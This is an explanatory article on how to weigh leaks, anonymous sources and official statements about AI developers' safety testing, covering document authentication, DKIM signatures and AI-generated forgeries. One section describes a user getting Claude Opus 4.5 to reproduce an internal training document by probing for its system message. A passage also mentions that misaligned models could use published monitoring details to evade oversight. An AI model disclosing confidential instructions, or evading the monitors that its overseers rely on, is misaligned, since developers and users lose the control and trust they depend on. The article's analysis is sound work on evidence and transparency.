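# Weighing leaked documents against official statements when assessing AI developers

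## What are leaked documents and official statements evidence of?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them, but they keep most of the records private. Outsiders learn about this work from two kinds of source. An official statement is anything a developer says in its own name, such as a spokesperson's reply or a legally required filing. A leaked document is an internal record that reaches a reporter or the public without its owner's permission. The two often conflict, so regulators, journalists and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each.

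Such a conflict often comes down to a question of fact, such as whether a developer finished the safety tests it promised to run before releasing a model. OpenAI has made a fairly detailed promise of this kind. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company evaluates its most advanced models before deployment and writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group works from two reports, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI followed all these steps before a given release, the process left written records.

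*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists the records an outside reviewer could use to check whether a company follows its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. The paper also rates how confidential each record is. The table gives the ratings for the records most relevant to the promised tests.

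| Record | What it could show | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, blog posts | Which tests the developer reports, with what results | Public |
| Internal reports | How an experiment or an incident unfolded | Low |
| Approval emails, request tickets | Who signed off, when, and on what conditions | Medium |
| Board minutes | Whether directors heard about gaps in testing | Medium |
| Staff emails and message threads | Whether staff thought the tests were incomplete | High |
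| Evaluation results | What the tests found | High |
| System logs | When each test ran, and on which version of the model | High |

A low rating does not make a record public. Of these records, outsiders can read only the blog posts and the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards). Staff see more, but far from everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI's employees request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Homewood and colleagues point out that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects can also be unsure whether the company keeps to its framework. An insider who leaks a document may therefore have seen only part of the process. A few outsiders have recently come closer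 to the records. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would examine its safeguards and monitoring on site.

### What developers publish

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors. The report also describes system cards as common practice. But developers keep private much of what they know about the safety problems that came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Outside checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and partly because there is so little public information to check against.

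A system card usually gives a test result without the means of checking it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) identifies what a reader would need to check each common type of claim. For example, a developer may state that outside testers found no worrying increase in a user's ability to make chemical or biological weapons. A reader needs the test protocol and the reason for the chosen threshold to judge that statement, and developers almost never publish either. When a developer claims that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the set of prompts is typically missing.

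Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They chose it because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. But key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. The paper is a position paper arguing for stricter rules, and its table describes typical practice without counting system cards. Still, the Mythos case suggests that a company can publish a great deal without settling the question about the promised tests.

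Broader measurements also show that developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and it scored several companies for the first time. Even a report that looks complete is limited evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting test results, warns that a high completeness score reflects good documentation, which a developer can achieve while omitting whatever exists only in its process records.

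Outsiders know least about models that developers use in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies ought to report about these models, including how long they work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have disclosed a little about their internal use. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to debug the training of later Codex versions. But developers publish system cards when they release models, so internal work unconnected to a release can go unreported. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot read these summaries.

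### Why developers keep the rest private

Some of these records would do harm in the wrong hands. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models also shows how to evade the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues count misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) among the possible readers. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are even more sensitive. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want far more disclosure, accept that a developer may be unable to show some of these tests even to a confidential reviewer. Sharing records with trusted readers also carries risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study of public companies that found 247 security incidents arising through third parties between 2000 and 2020.

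Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason to keep documents private. Rivals could use figures on how a company divides its computing power to learn about a new training run well before release. The harm could also extend beyond the company's profits, because a competitor that learns a rival has moved computing power into automated AI research may feel pushed to do the same, faster. Privacy is another reason. Message threads and test logs can contain customers' data or the names of employees and outside testers, and people wrote the messages for their colleagues.

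Lawyers may also advise a company against publishing its internal records. Homewood and colleagues note that a court may later treat a record as proof of negligence if it shows that the company knew of a potential harm and did nothing adequate about it. Many jurisdictions protect what clients tell their lawyers, so that clients can describe their problems frankly, but publication can forfeit that protection. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry about mandatory disclosure that is perhaps the hardest to answer. If every unfavourable finding has to come out, a company has a reason to look less closely at itself, and its staff have a reason to write less down. Leaks could plausibly have the same effect.

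These reasons count more against publishing records to the whole world than against showing them to a regulator or an auditor in confidence, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for the sensitive parts. They concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the records reveal. Bengio and colleagues accept developers' reasons for withholding information about training data as legitimate, but add that withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Careful and careless developers would both keep their test logs private, so an outsider can infer little about how careful a developer is from the fact that a log is unpublished.

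### Kinds of leak and kinds of official statement

The word "leak" covers both documents that insiders pass on and accounts they give without handing any over. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) uses internal emails to report that employees worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. A reader can at least ask to see the wording and date of an email, but an account without documents leaves the reader dependent on the sources' memory and the reporter's care.

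An accidental exposure happens when a developer leaves a draft or a database where strangers can open it. Nobody selected that material to make a case, although whoever finds it still chooses what to quote. Stolen files come from an intruder, who may have altered some of them and may work for a competitor or a government.

Official statements differ mainly in how much detail they contain and in the consequences of a false one. A press reply is a sentence or two for a single article. When Mills asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Voluntary reports, which include system cards and essays such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), are longer, and the company decides what goes into them.

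The law sets at least part of the contents of a legal filing, and a regulator may be able to punish a false one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits OpenAI to recording its risk assessments in a Model Report and to publishing details separately in system cards or other reports at launch, so one release can produce two official accounts. Sworn testimony is the most tightly constrained, because a named person answers under oath, at the risk of prosecution for perjury, and an opposing lawyer can usually ask the follow-up question that a press office would ignore.

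### Four questions to keep apart

In an invented case, a reporter obtains a message that a test engineer sent just before a release, saying "the biology tests aren't done and we are shipping anyway." The company replies that it tested the model in line with its framework. Asking four narrower questions is more useful than asking who is lying, as readers tend to do.

Is the document genuine? To authenticate the message is to show that this engineer wrote it on that date, and nothing more.

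An authentic leaked document can still be inaccurate. An engineer who wrote that tests were unfinished may have been sincere but wrong. Another team may have finished them overnight, or the outstanding work may have been an optional repeat. A forged document can also describe an event that really took place.

A single leaked message about an unfinished test cannot show whether leaving tests unfinished is typical of the company's practice, especially when someone chose the message because it was striking. One unfinished test in forty releases would be a lapse, but one at every release would mean that the framework did little to constrain the company.

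Whether a leaked document contradicts an official statement or only seems to depends on the exact wording, which people check less often than they should. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may" seek input from outside experts. A leaked note showing that no outside expert examined a particular model would look bad but would not contradict that sentence. Similarly, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs, but called full safety cases (comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk) an aspiration. A training run without a full safety case would fall short of that aspiration but would not break a promise.

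In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. It also cited Johannes Heidecke, then the company's chief of preparedness, who said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". Both the reports and Heidecke could be right. Internal schedules could show that the reviews got shorter, but not whether they still covered as much ground. Only a list of the tests run before and after the change would show that.

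### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

These questions seldom have certain answers, so it helps to reason with probabilities. The prior probability is how likely a claim was before the new evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Converting the prior probability to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

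Let the claim be that the developer released its model with a promised test unfinished. Suppose a reader starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then the engineer's message appears. Suppose further that such a message would reach a reporter in 30% of the cases where the test really was unfinished, and in 5% of the cases where it was complete. The 5% has to cover every innocent route to the same evidence, including forgery, an engineer's mistake and a test that ended overnight. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6:

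new odds = (1/9) × 6 = 6/9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

The message has made the claim four times as probable, but the claim is still more likely false than true. A second reader who starts at 50% and gives the message the same weight ends at 6/7, or about 86%. The two readers differ only in what they already believed about the developer, so arguing over the message will not resolve their disagreement.

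All these figures are invented, and the prior is especially hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a reason to set different priors for different companies and for different promises by the same company. The same calculation applies to the official reply. If the company would have issued the sentence about following its framework whether or not the test was complete, the likelihood ratio of that sentence is 1, and it does not change the probability either reader reached after seeing the leaked message.

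## How can a leaked document be shown to be genuine?

Authenticating a document can greatly change how much it should sway a reader. In the example of the engineer's message, forgery was one of the innocent explanations included in the 5% figure. Suppose it accounts for two of those five percentage points. If a reporter rules it out, the likelihood ratio rises from 6 (30/5) to 10 (30/3), and a reader who started at 10% reaches about 53% instead of 40%.

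The right check depends on the material, as Micah Lee, a journalist who specialises in leaked data, says in a 2023 Intercept extract from his book *Hacks, Leaks, and Revelations*. He advises reporters to explain briefly why they trust a dataset, and to say so if they could not authenticate it.

### Provenance and metadata

A reporter can often test a source's account of a document's provenance, meaning where it came from and whose hands it passed through. In late 2021 an anonymous hacker sent Lee records of patients of telehealth companies that worked with America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group. The hacker said a program had gathered the records by sending thousands of requests to one company's website. Lee opened an account on the site and found that it collected exactly the information the dataset held on each patient. Category names and ID numbers matched too. This supported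 the hacker's story, but someone who knew the site could have filled the same fields with invented people, so Lee kept checking.

Metadata is the information that software stores with a file, such as the author's name, the creation date and the program used. It is more useful for exposing a forgery than for ruling one out. A memo dated 2023 is suspect if its metadata gives a creation date in 2025, though someone may simply have saved a new copy. A matching date proves little, because anyone can edit it. Missing metadata also proves little, because careful sources and forgers both remove it to avoid being caught.

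In September 2004, CBS News relied on memos of poor provenance for a *60 Minutes Wednesday* report on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos, attributed to his late commander, Jerry Killian, suggested that Bush had disobeyed an order to take a physical exam. Critics said that someone had probably made them on a modern word processor. CBS defended the story for 12 days before conceding that it could not authenticate the memos. It had only photocopies, which do not preserve the ink or paper of an original. Bill Burkett, the retired Guard officer who supplied them, admitted misleading CBS about their source.

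An independent panel found that CBS had neglected basic journalistic standards. It named competition and great deference to a respected producer and the anchor among the causes, according to PBS (2005). The head of CBS News had urged caution before the broadcast, but he was still pressing his staff for better evidence after it. CBS had treated the memos as genuine before anyone had established that they were. The panel did not call the memos outright forgeries. *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather*, by the lawyer James Goodale (2005), criticized the panel's work. Without originals or a reliable history, it may be impossible to prove a document either genuine or forged.

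### Cryptographic signatures on emails

An email can carry much stronger proof than a photocopy. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using a system called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, which engineers designed to stop spammers from faking the sender's address. It works in four steps:

1. The sending server reduces the message body and most of the headers (sender, date, subject and so on) to a hash, a short string that changes if the text changes.
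2. The server signs the hash with a private key that only the domain's operator should hold, and attaches the signature to the message.
3. The operator publishes a matching public key in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory of addresses.
4. Anyone who has the full message can fetch the public key, recompute the hash and test the signature.

Most DKIM keys use a method called RSA. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. For a hash *h*, padded to a standard length, the server computes the signature *s*:

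*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

"Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The person checking the signature computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and should get *h* back. To forge a signature, an outsider would normally have to steal *d* or calculate it from the prime factors of *n*, which are harder to find as *n* gets longer.

A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's key signed the email and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. It does not identify the writer, who may have used a colleague's account. It also does not show whether the email is true or what the rest of the conversation contained. Only emails in their original form can be checked this way, so there is no signature to test if the engineer in the example wrote in a workplace chat or the source sent the reporter a screenshot of an email.

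News organisations have used DKIM on several disputed leaks, some of which the cryptographer Matthew Green lists in his 2020 essay *Ok Google*. WikiLeaks displayed the signature status of each email stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and the Associated Press used DKIM in 2018 to verify emails linking a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr. Green regards this use as an unfortunate accident, because it makes stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers. He wants Google to publish its private keys once it stops using them. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message, so a signature would count as evidence only if someone could show that they had the email before the key was published.

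Old emails are hard to check because companies replace their signing keys from time to time, and the new public key overwrites the old one in the directory. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a registry of about a million keys that its developers built to keep old keys available. A reporter who uses such a registry has to trust that its records are correct.

A valid DKIM signature is also weaker evidence if its key is short. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google was signing with 512-bit keys, which rented computers could crack within hours, and forged emails from the company's founders. Researchers cracked another 512-bit key in late 2024 for about 8 euros, according to heise's *Emails*. Almost half of the DKIM keys they had examined that year were 1,024 bits or shorter. CERT/CC notes that the standard requires at least 1,024 bits for long-lived keys.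 A well-funded forger may now be able to crack keys of that length too, so anyone who cites a valid signature should state the key's length. A missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery, because DKIM is optional and a server that relays the email can remove the signature.

### Comparison with other records

Most leaked material has no signature, so reporters compare it with records that the source did not supply. To check whether the patients in his dataset were real, Lee compared the email addresses of the 72,000 who had paid for a consultation with about 38,000 addresses that a different hacker had taken from Gab, a social network popular with anti-vaccine activists. Several appeared in both, so he read those users' public posts. According to the leaked notes, one patient had a consultation four days after opening an account. About a month later, the patient posted on Gab that the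 group's drugs had finally arrived. A forger would have needed to know about that post and write a medical record to match it.

Sometimes a reporter can get a second copy from a system that the source does not control. In early 2018 a WikiLeaks volunteer sent Lee a file of 11,000 private Twitter messages between WikiLeaks and its supporters. Anyone could have edited the file, so Lee asked for access to the volunteer's account, logged in, found the same conversation on Twitter's servers, and downloaded a separate copy to compare. Faking those messages would have required an insider at Twitter. An accidental exposure, such as Anthropic's in March 2026, can allow a similar check if a reporter reaches the files before the company closes access.

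In the Panama Papers leak, an anonymous source sent the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung about 2.6 terabytes of files from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama, over several months. The files covered 214,488 offshore entities, according to ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that shared the work. The newspaper and its partners compared the files with public registers, court rulings and witness testimony, its reporter Bastian Obermayer said in Inquirer's *News group claims huge trove of data on offshore accounts*. They also had an earlier set of the firm's documents for comparison. German prosecutors had bought files on the firm from an anonymous seller for nearly 1 million euros, DW reported. The newspaper's editor told Malaysiakini that his staff had cross-checked thousands of documents against material they already held.

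The earlier files are good evidence only if the person behind the later leak could not have copied from them, which is hard to establish when both sources are anonymous. The registers and court rulings are less open to this problem, because a forger would have had to match thousands of invented details to records in many countries. Reporters covering AI developers have much less to check a leak against. No public register lists the safety tests a company has run, so they have to rely on system cards, court exhibits, earlier leaks and what former employees remember of the company's forms and procedures.

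Even if some files in a leak match their originals, others may have been altered. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) studied files that hackers had stolen from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government. CyberBerkut, a group that presents itself as pro-Russian activists, published several of them without visible changes, but someone had rewritten one, a report on an investigative project at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, while the altered version listed 24 and left out most mentions of the broadcaster. The changes made it look as though Satter was paying for articles in many outlets, including work by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Almost all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found nearly all of them.

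Citizen Lab found the changes because Satter supplied his original. CyberBerkut had posted the altered report as screen captures, which had no metadata to examine. In a related case, someone had altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making charity, and another website later published unaltered copies. The altered versions contained small slips, such as a sum of money in a column meant for dates, which a more careful forger might have avoided.

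Spot checks are a poor defence against a leak that mixes a few altered files with genuine ones. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 leaked files contain changes and a reporter checks 50 at random against the originals. Each altered file has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all three escape is about 0.95³, or 86%. The reporter would probably find 50 genuine files and trust the rest. It is better to check the specific document and sentence that the story depends on.

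### Inside knowledge and AI-generated forgeries

Reporters also look for details that only an insider would know, such as a project's code name or the date of an unannounced meeting. Such details are evidence only once someone has confirmed them. The altered Satter report mentioned a forthcoming newspaper article, which looked like inside knowledge, but Citizen Lab could not find any sign that the article had appeared. A detail that earlier leaks have already made public is weak evidence. Even confirmed insider details don't prove that a document is genuine, because an employee who knows them could forge one.

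An anonymous Reddit post tested these checks in January 2026. The user, who claimed to be an engineer at a food-delivery company, alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse-paid jobs to those who seemed most desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets lent the claims credibility.

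In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton recounts asking the user for proof. The user sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred, and then an 18-page paper marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. The paper described the technology behind the score, and Newton admits it fooled him at first. He became suspicious when the user could not name any current or former colleague who might help explain it.

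Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect the invisible watermark Google puts in images its AI makes. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation and later deleted the account. Engadget pointed out another flaw: the badge was labeled "Uber Eats", where a real one would be labeled "Uber". Pringle (2026) reported that DoorDash and Uber Eats both denied the claims, and that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who found such a practice acceptable.

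Finding the watermark was decisive, but Newton would have learned much less if Gemini had found none, since the forger could have used another company's tool. He also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found several mistakes and said that companies write up experiments in narrow documents and do not put plans to exploit people and evade regulators in writing. This paper, however, offered support for every allegation in the Reddit post, including some unrelated to its supposed subject. Still, it is risky to reject a document on the grounds that no company would write such a thing. Meta, for example, has confirmed that a startling set of internal rules for its chatbots was genuine.

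Newton would once have found an 18-page technical paper convincing because few hoaxers would have taken the trouble to write one. Invented figures show how much this has changed. Suppose that a reporter gives an anonymous source a 20% chance of being genuine, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that 30% of genuine sources could supply such a paper. If only 1% of hoaxers would make one by hand, its arrival has a likelihood ratio of 30:

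(1/4) × 30 = 7.5, a probability of about 88%.

If AI tools let 20% of hoaxers produce one, the ratio drops to 1.5:

(1/4) × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

Length, fluent jargon and professional formatting are now weak evidence that a document is genuine, because a language model can write a plausible test report in minutes. This matters for leaks about AI developers, where a convincing document would naturally be long and technical. Checks that depend on something outside the forger's control have kept more of their value. These include finding a matching record on the company's server or a colleague who remembers the test, since a language model can't supply either.

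### The text recovered from Claude

In late 2025, a document leaked from an AI model. Richard Weiss was trying to get Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, to reveal its system message, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The output sometimes mentioned a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss got the model to produce its full text. The text was about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and described the character and values that Claude should have. People soon called it the "soul document".

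Weiss first suspected that Claude had made up the document, as language models often do when someone asks for hidden instructions. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss had the model generate the response ten more times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis. This made a one-off invention very unlikely, because a model that makes up thousands of words will normally write them differently each time.

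But all ten copies came from one model answering the same request, so they were not independent sources. If training had left Claude with a garbled version of a real document, every copy could contain the same errors. The repetition also could not show who wrote the text, or whether Anthropic had used it to shape the model's behaviour. Other users later reported getting matching passages, which was somewhat better evidence, but they were questioning the same model, and some may have prompted it with lines from the version Weiss had published.

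Within days, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" that the company had used in training, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*. She also said that such extractions were largely faithful but not always exact, according to a summary by Particle.news. Her confirmation therefore does not establish that every sentence Weiss recovered was exact.

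In January 2026 Anthropic published a full version under the name "constitution". It was more than 35,000 tokens long, over twice the length of the text Weiss had recovered (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic had said it was still revising the document, so a sentence that appears in Weiss's text but not in the published version could be an error by the model or a later cut by the company, and only the version used in training could show which.

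### Putting the document to the company

A reporter who has done these checks will usually ask the company about the document before publishing, which gives the company a chance to point out a forgery or a missing page. The reporter can read out passages instead of sending the file, since small differences between copies could reveal who leaked it. It also helps to ask separately whether the document is genuine and whether its contents are accurate, because a company asked both at once may answer only the second question.

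A company's confirmation is strong evidence that a damaging document is genuine, because the company can compare it with the original and has a strong reason to expose a fake. Suppose the company would confirm 30% of genuine documents of this kind and mistakenly confirm 0.3% of forged ones. The likelihood ratio is then 100, far higher than most outside checks could achieve. Confirmation is slightly weaker evidence when the document flatters the company, which might be happy to see it circulate. The soul document did Anthropic no obvious harm, but Askell, who confirmed it, was in a position to know, and Anthropic would have gained little by adopting a text its model had invented.

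"No comment" is weak evidence because companies say it about both genuine and forged documents. A company may refuse to discuss any leak as a matter of policy, or its lawyers may advise silence during a court case. Citizen Lab adds that victims of a theft may stay silent about a forgery because they can't release the original, are forbidden to, or don't want to fact-check their own stolen files in public. If a company would decline to comment on 60% of genuine documents and 40% of forged ones, its silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of the document being genuine.

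A claim that a leak contains forgeries is more informative if it identifies them. During the 2017 French election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign said that fakes were mixed in with its stolen emails, and after the vote its staff said they had probably planted some themselves to waste the hackers' time. Such a general warning casts doubt on every file, and outsiders cannot test it. If a company says a particular paragraph is false and shows the original, outsiders can check the claim. If it disputes a document's conclusions at length but never its wording, the document is probably genuine, because a company that had found a forgery would probably say so first.

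## How reliable are reports that rest on anonymous insiders?

Many reports about AI developers include no document to authenticate. Current or former employees tell a reporter what happened, and the newsroom identifies them only by a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter". Readers cannot question these sources or look up their records, but they can check the newsroom's rules on anonymous sources and read the phrase closely.

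### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press prints anonymous material only under three conditions, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. The source must be unwilling to give it on any other terms. The source must also be reliable and in a position to know. The agency also routinely wants more than one independent source, and a manager has to approve.

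Reuters has similar rules. In its handbook, Reuters (2008) called anonymous sources the weakest kind and told reporters to normally have two or three. A story could rest on one unnamed person only as an exception, with a supervisor's approval, and only if that person had taken part in the events or officially represented someone who had. A newer version, *Standards & Values*, keeps this exception, but named sources are now preferable "in most circumstances" rather than "always". In both versions, Reuters tells reporters to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove their own story.

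The New York Times tightened its rules on anonymous sources in March 2016. Eight months earlier, it had relied on such sources to report that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, and then had to retreat from the claim. Under the new rules, which Poynter (2016) printed in full, one of the paper's most senior editors must approve any story whose main point depends on unnamed people, and at least one editor must know who each source is. NPR (2025) describes much the same practice for its Washington reporting, where a senior editor knows who the source is and how they got the information.

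An editor who insisted on a name would have stopped the food-delivery hoax, whose author disappeared when a reporter asked for one. The rules give less protection against a real employee who is mistaken or has a grudge. They also work only when people follow them, and the Times admitted in its memo that it had sometimes published anonymous claims "without enough questions or skepticism".

### How to read the attribution

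How a source knows something usually matters more than how many sources there are. "A person familiar with the testing" could be the engineer who ran the tests or someone who heard about them secondhand. Reuters warns its journalists that labels such as "industry sources" can imply a lack of first-hand information, and tells them to negotiate for a more exact description. If a report about an AI developer uses only a vague label, the source may have refused a narrower one because few people would fit it, or may have no first-hand knowledge of the events.

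The number of sources still matters somewhat. Reuters forbids its reporters to write "sources" when they have only one. But two employees who heard about a meeting from the same colleague are not independent sources, and readers can rarely tell this from the attribution.

A document the reporter has "seen" or "reviewed" is better evidence than one the sources only "described". AP asks its reporters to explain, as far as they can, how they obtained a leaked document.

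Newsrooms usually give a reason for granting anonymity, but it seldom helps readers judge the source. In 2010 a New York Times editor complained in a memo, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, that readers learned little from stock explanations. The paper had used "not authorized" to speak, or something close to it, nearly 300 times in a year. To judge a source's likely slant, readers need to know why that person called a reporter, and fear of losing a job explains only why the person wants to stay unnamed.

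Some unnamed sources defend the company, too. AP complains that paid spokespeople often ask for anonymity simply because it is convenient. An unnamed official who defends a company deserves the same scrutiny as an unnamed employee who criticizes it.

### What reporters do in practice

Shapiro et al. studied how journalists check stories in practice by interviewing 28 Canadian newspaper journalists, each of whom reconstructed how they had checked one published story. Half of the stories had recently won awards, and the researchers picked the rest semi-randomly from comparable work. Nearly all the journalists cared strongly about accuracy, but their methods varied widely. They checked names, numbers and other concrete details most carefully, but often published other statements on one person's word.

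The study, published in 2013, calls verification a "strategic ritual", meaning partly a practice that sets journalists apart from other people who publish. Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of a standard book on journalism, told Poynter (2013) that the findings supported his view that reporters aspire to accuracy but lack rigorous routines for it. The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not verify what the journalists told them. Since people tend to exaggerate their own diligence, the journalists' actual checking may be somewhat less thorough than they described.

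Larger studies come from Israel. Godler and Reich, in *Journalistic evidence*, measured how reporters had cross-checked 847 items from print, radio, television and online news, to learn how journalists become confident in a claim when they cannot check everything. In 2019, Barnoy and Reich compared verified with unverified items and found that reporters decide whether to verify mainly by weighing risk against opportunity. They trust a source by default and start checking when something they know or believe counts against the claim. Many of the checks were shallow efforts to get technical details right.

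For *Justifying the news*, Reich and Barnoy interviewed reporters about how they had built their stories and found that the reporters routinely used evidence, often in ways the published text did not reveal. A reader who sees no evidence in an article therefore cannot assume that the reporter had none.

The findings probably give reasons both to trust and to doubt reports about AI developers. An accusation against a rich company with good lawyers is risky to print, so it should get more checking than most news. But a reporter who already believes that a company rushes its releases has little reason to doubt one more story of a rushed release. And if reporters check numbers more carefully than general descriptions, "the tests took a week" is likely to be more reliable than "the safety culture has collapsed", even when both come from the same person.

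### How often anonymous reports come true

Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of anonymous reports about AI safety. The nearest good measurement concerns company mergers, where outsiders eventually learn whether a rumour was right. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) studied which features of a newspaper article predict that a merger rumour will come true. They traced 501 rumours from 2000 to 2011 to the first article that reported each one, and about 92% of those articles relied on anonymous sources.

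A third of the rumours (167) came true, meaning that someone publicly bid for the company within a year. Only 15.8% led to a bid within a month, 15% correctly named the bidder, and 8.4% did both.

A rate of one in three sounds poor, but it can still represent strong evidence, because takeover bids are rare. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 3% of such companies would receive a bid in an ordinary year. The rumour has then moved the odds from 3/97 to 1/2:

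likelihood ratio = (1/2) ÷ (3/97) ≈ 16

An accuracy rate depends on both the strength of the reporting and how likely the event was to begin with. That alone makes it unsafe to apply the one-third figure to another subject.

There are other reasons to expect reports about testing to be more accurate than merger rumours. A merger rumour is a forecast, so Ahern and Sosyura had to count an article as inaccurate if it correctly described talks that later failed. A report that a developer cut short its tests describes something that has already happened and that a tester can remember. A trader who spreads a false takeover rumour can also profit from it within hours, whereas an employee who leaks an embarrassing story about an AI company risks a job and may hold shares that would lose value.

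But errors about mergers become public. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal reported 24 of the rumours in the sample, and 62.5% of them came true, so a reader could in principle have learned to trust him more than most. No one can compile such a record for reporters who cover safety testing, because the test logs stay private and a false report may never be exposed.

Some of the study's findings about which articles to trust could plausibly apply to reports about AI developers. Rumours were more often right when the article gave a specific price and when the reporter specialised in the industry. They were less often right when the article relied on words such as "maybe" and "appears". Rumours about large companies and famous brands were also less accurate, perhaps because newspapers will print a story with weaker evidence if many people want to read it. That is a reason for caution with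 reports about OpenAI, which is highly newsworthy.

Anonymity made no measurable difference to accuracy. But only 8% of the articles named a source, and many of the people named were analysts or fund managers with no inside knowledge, so this is weak evidence on whether named insiders are more accurate than unnamed ones. Investors still reacted more strongly to the anonymous rumours, perhaps because they assumed that sources who withheld their names must know something.

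### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of a particular report, two questions that readers tend to merge. Under the Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence, an analyst grades the source with a letter and the report with a number.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the report |
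|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

An honest engineer whose claim the system card contradicts might get B4, while a former employee with a history of exaggeration might get D1 for a claim the company has confirmed. To the public, most unnamed sources are an F, which means only that there is no record to judge them by. An editor who knows the source's name may be able to give a better grade, but readers then have to decide how far to trust the editor. Readers can still judge the number, which rates the claim, for themselves by looking for other evidence.

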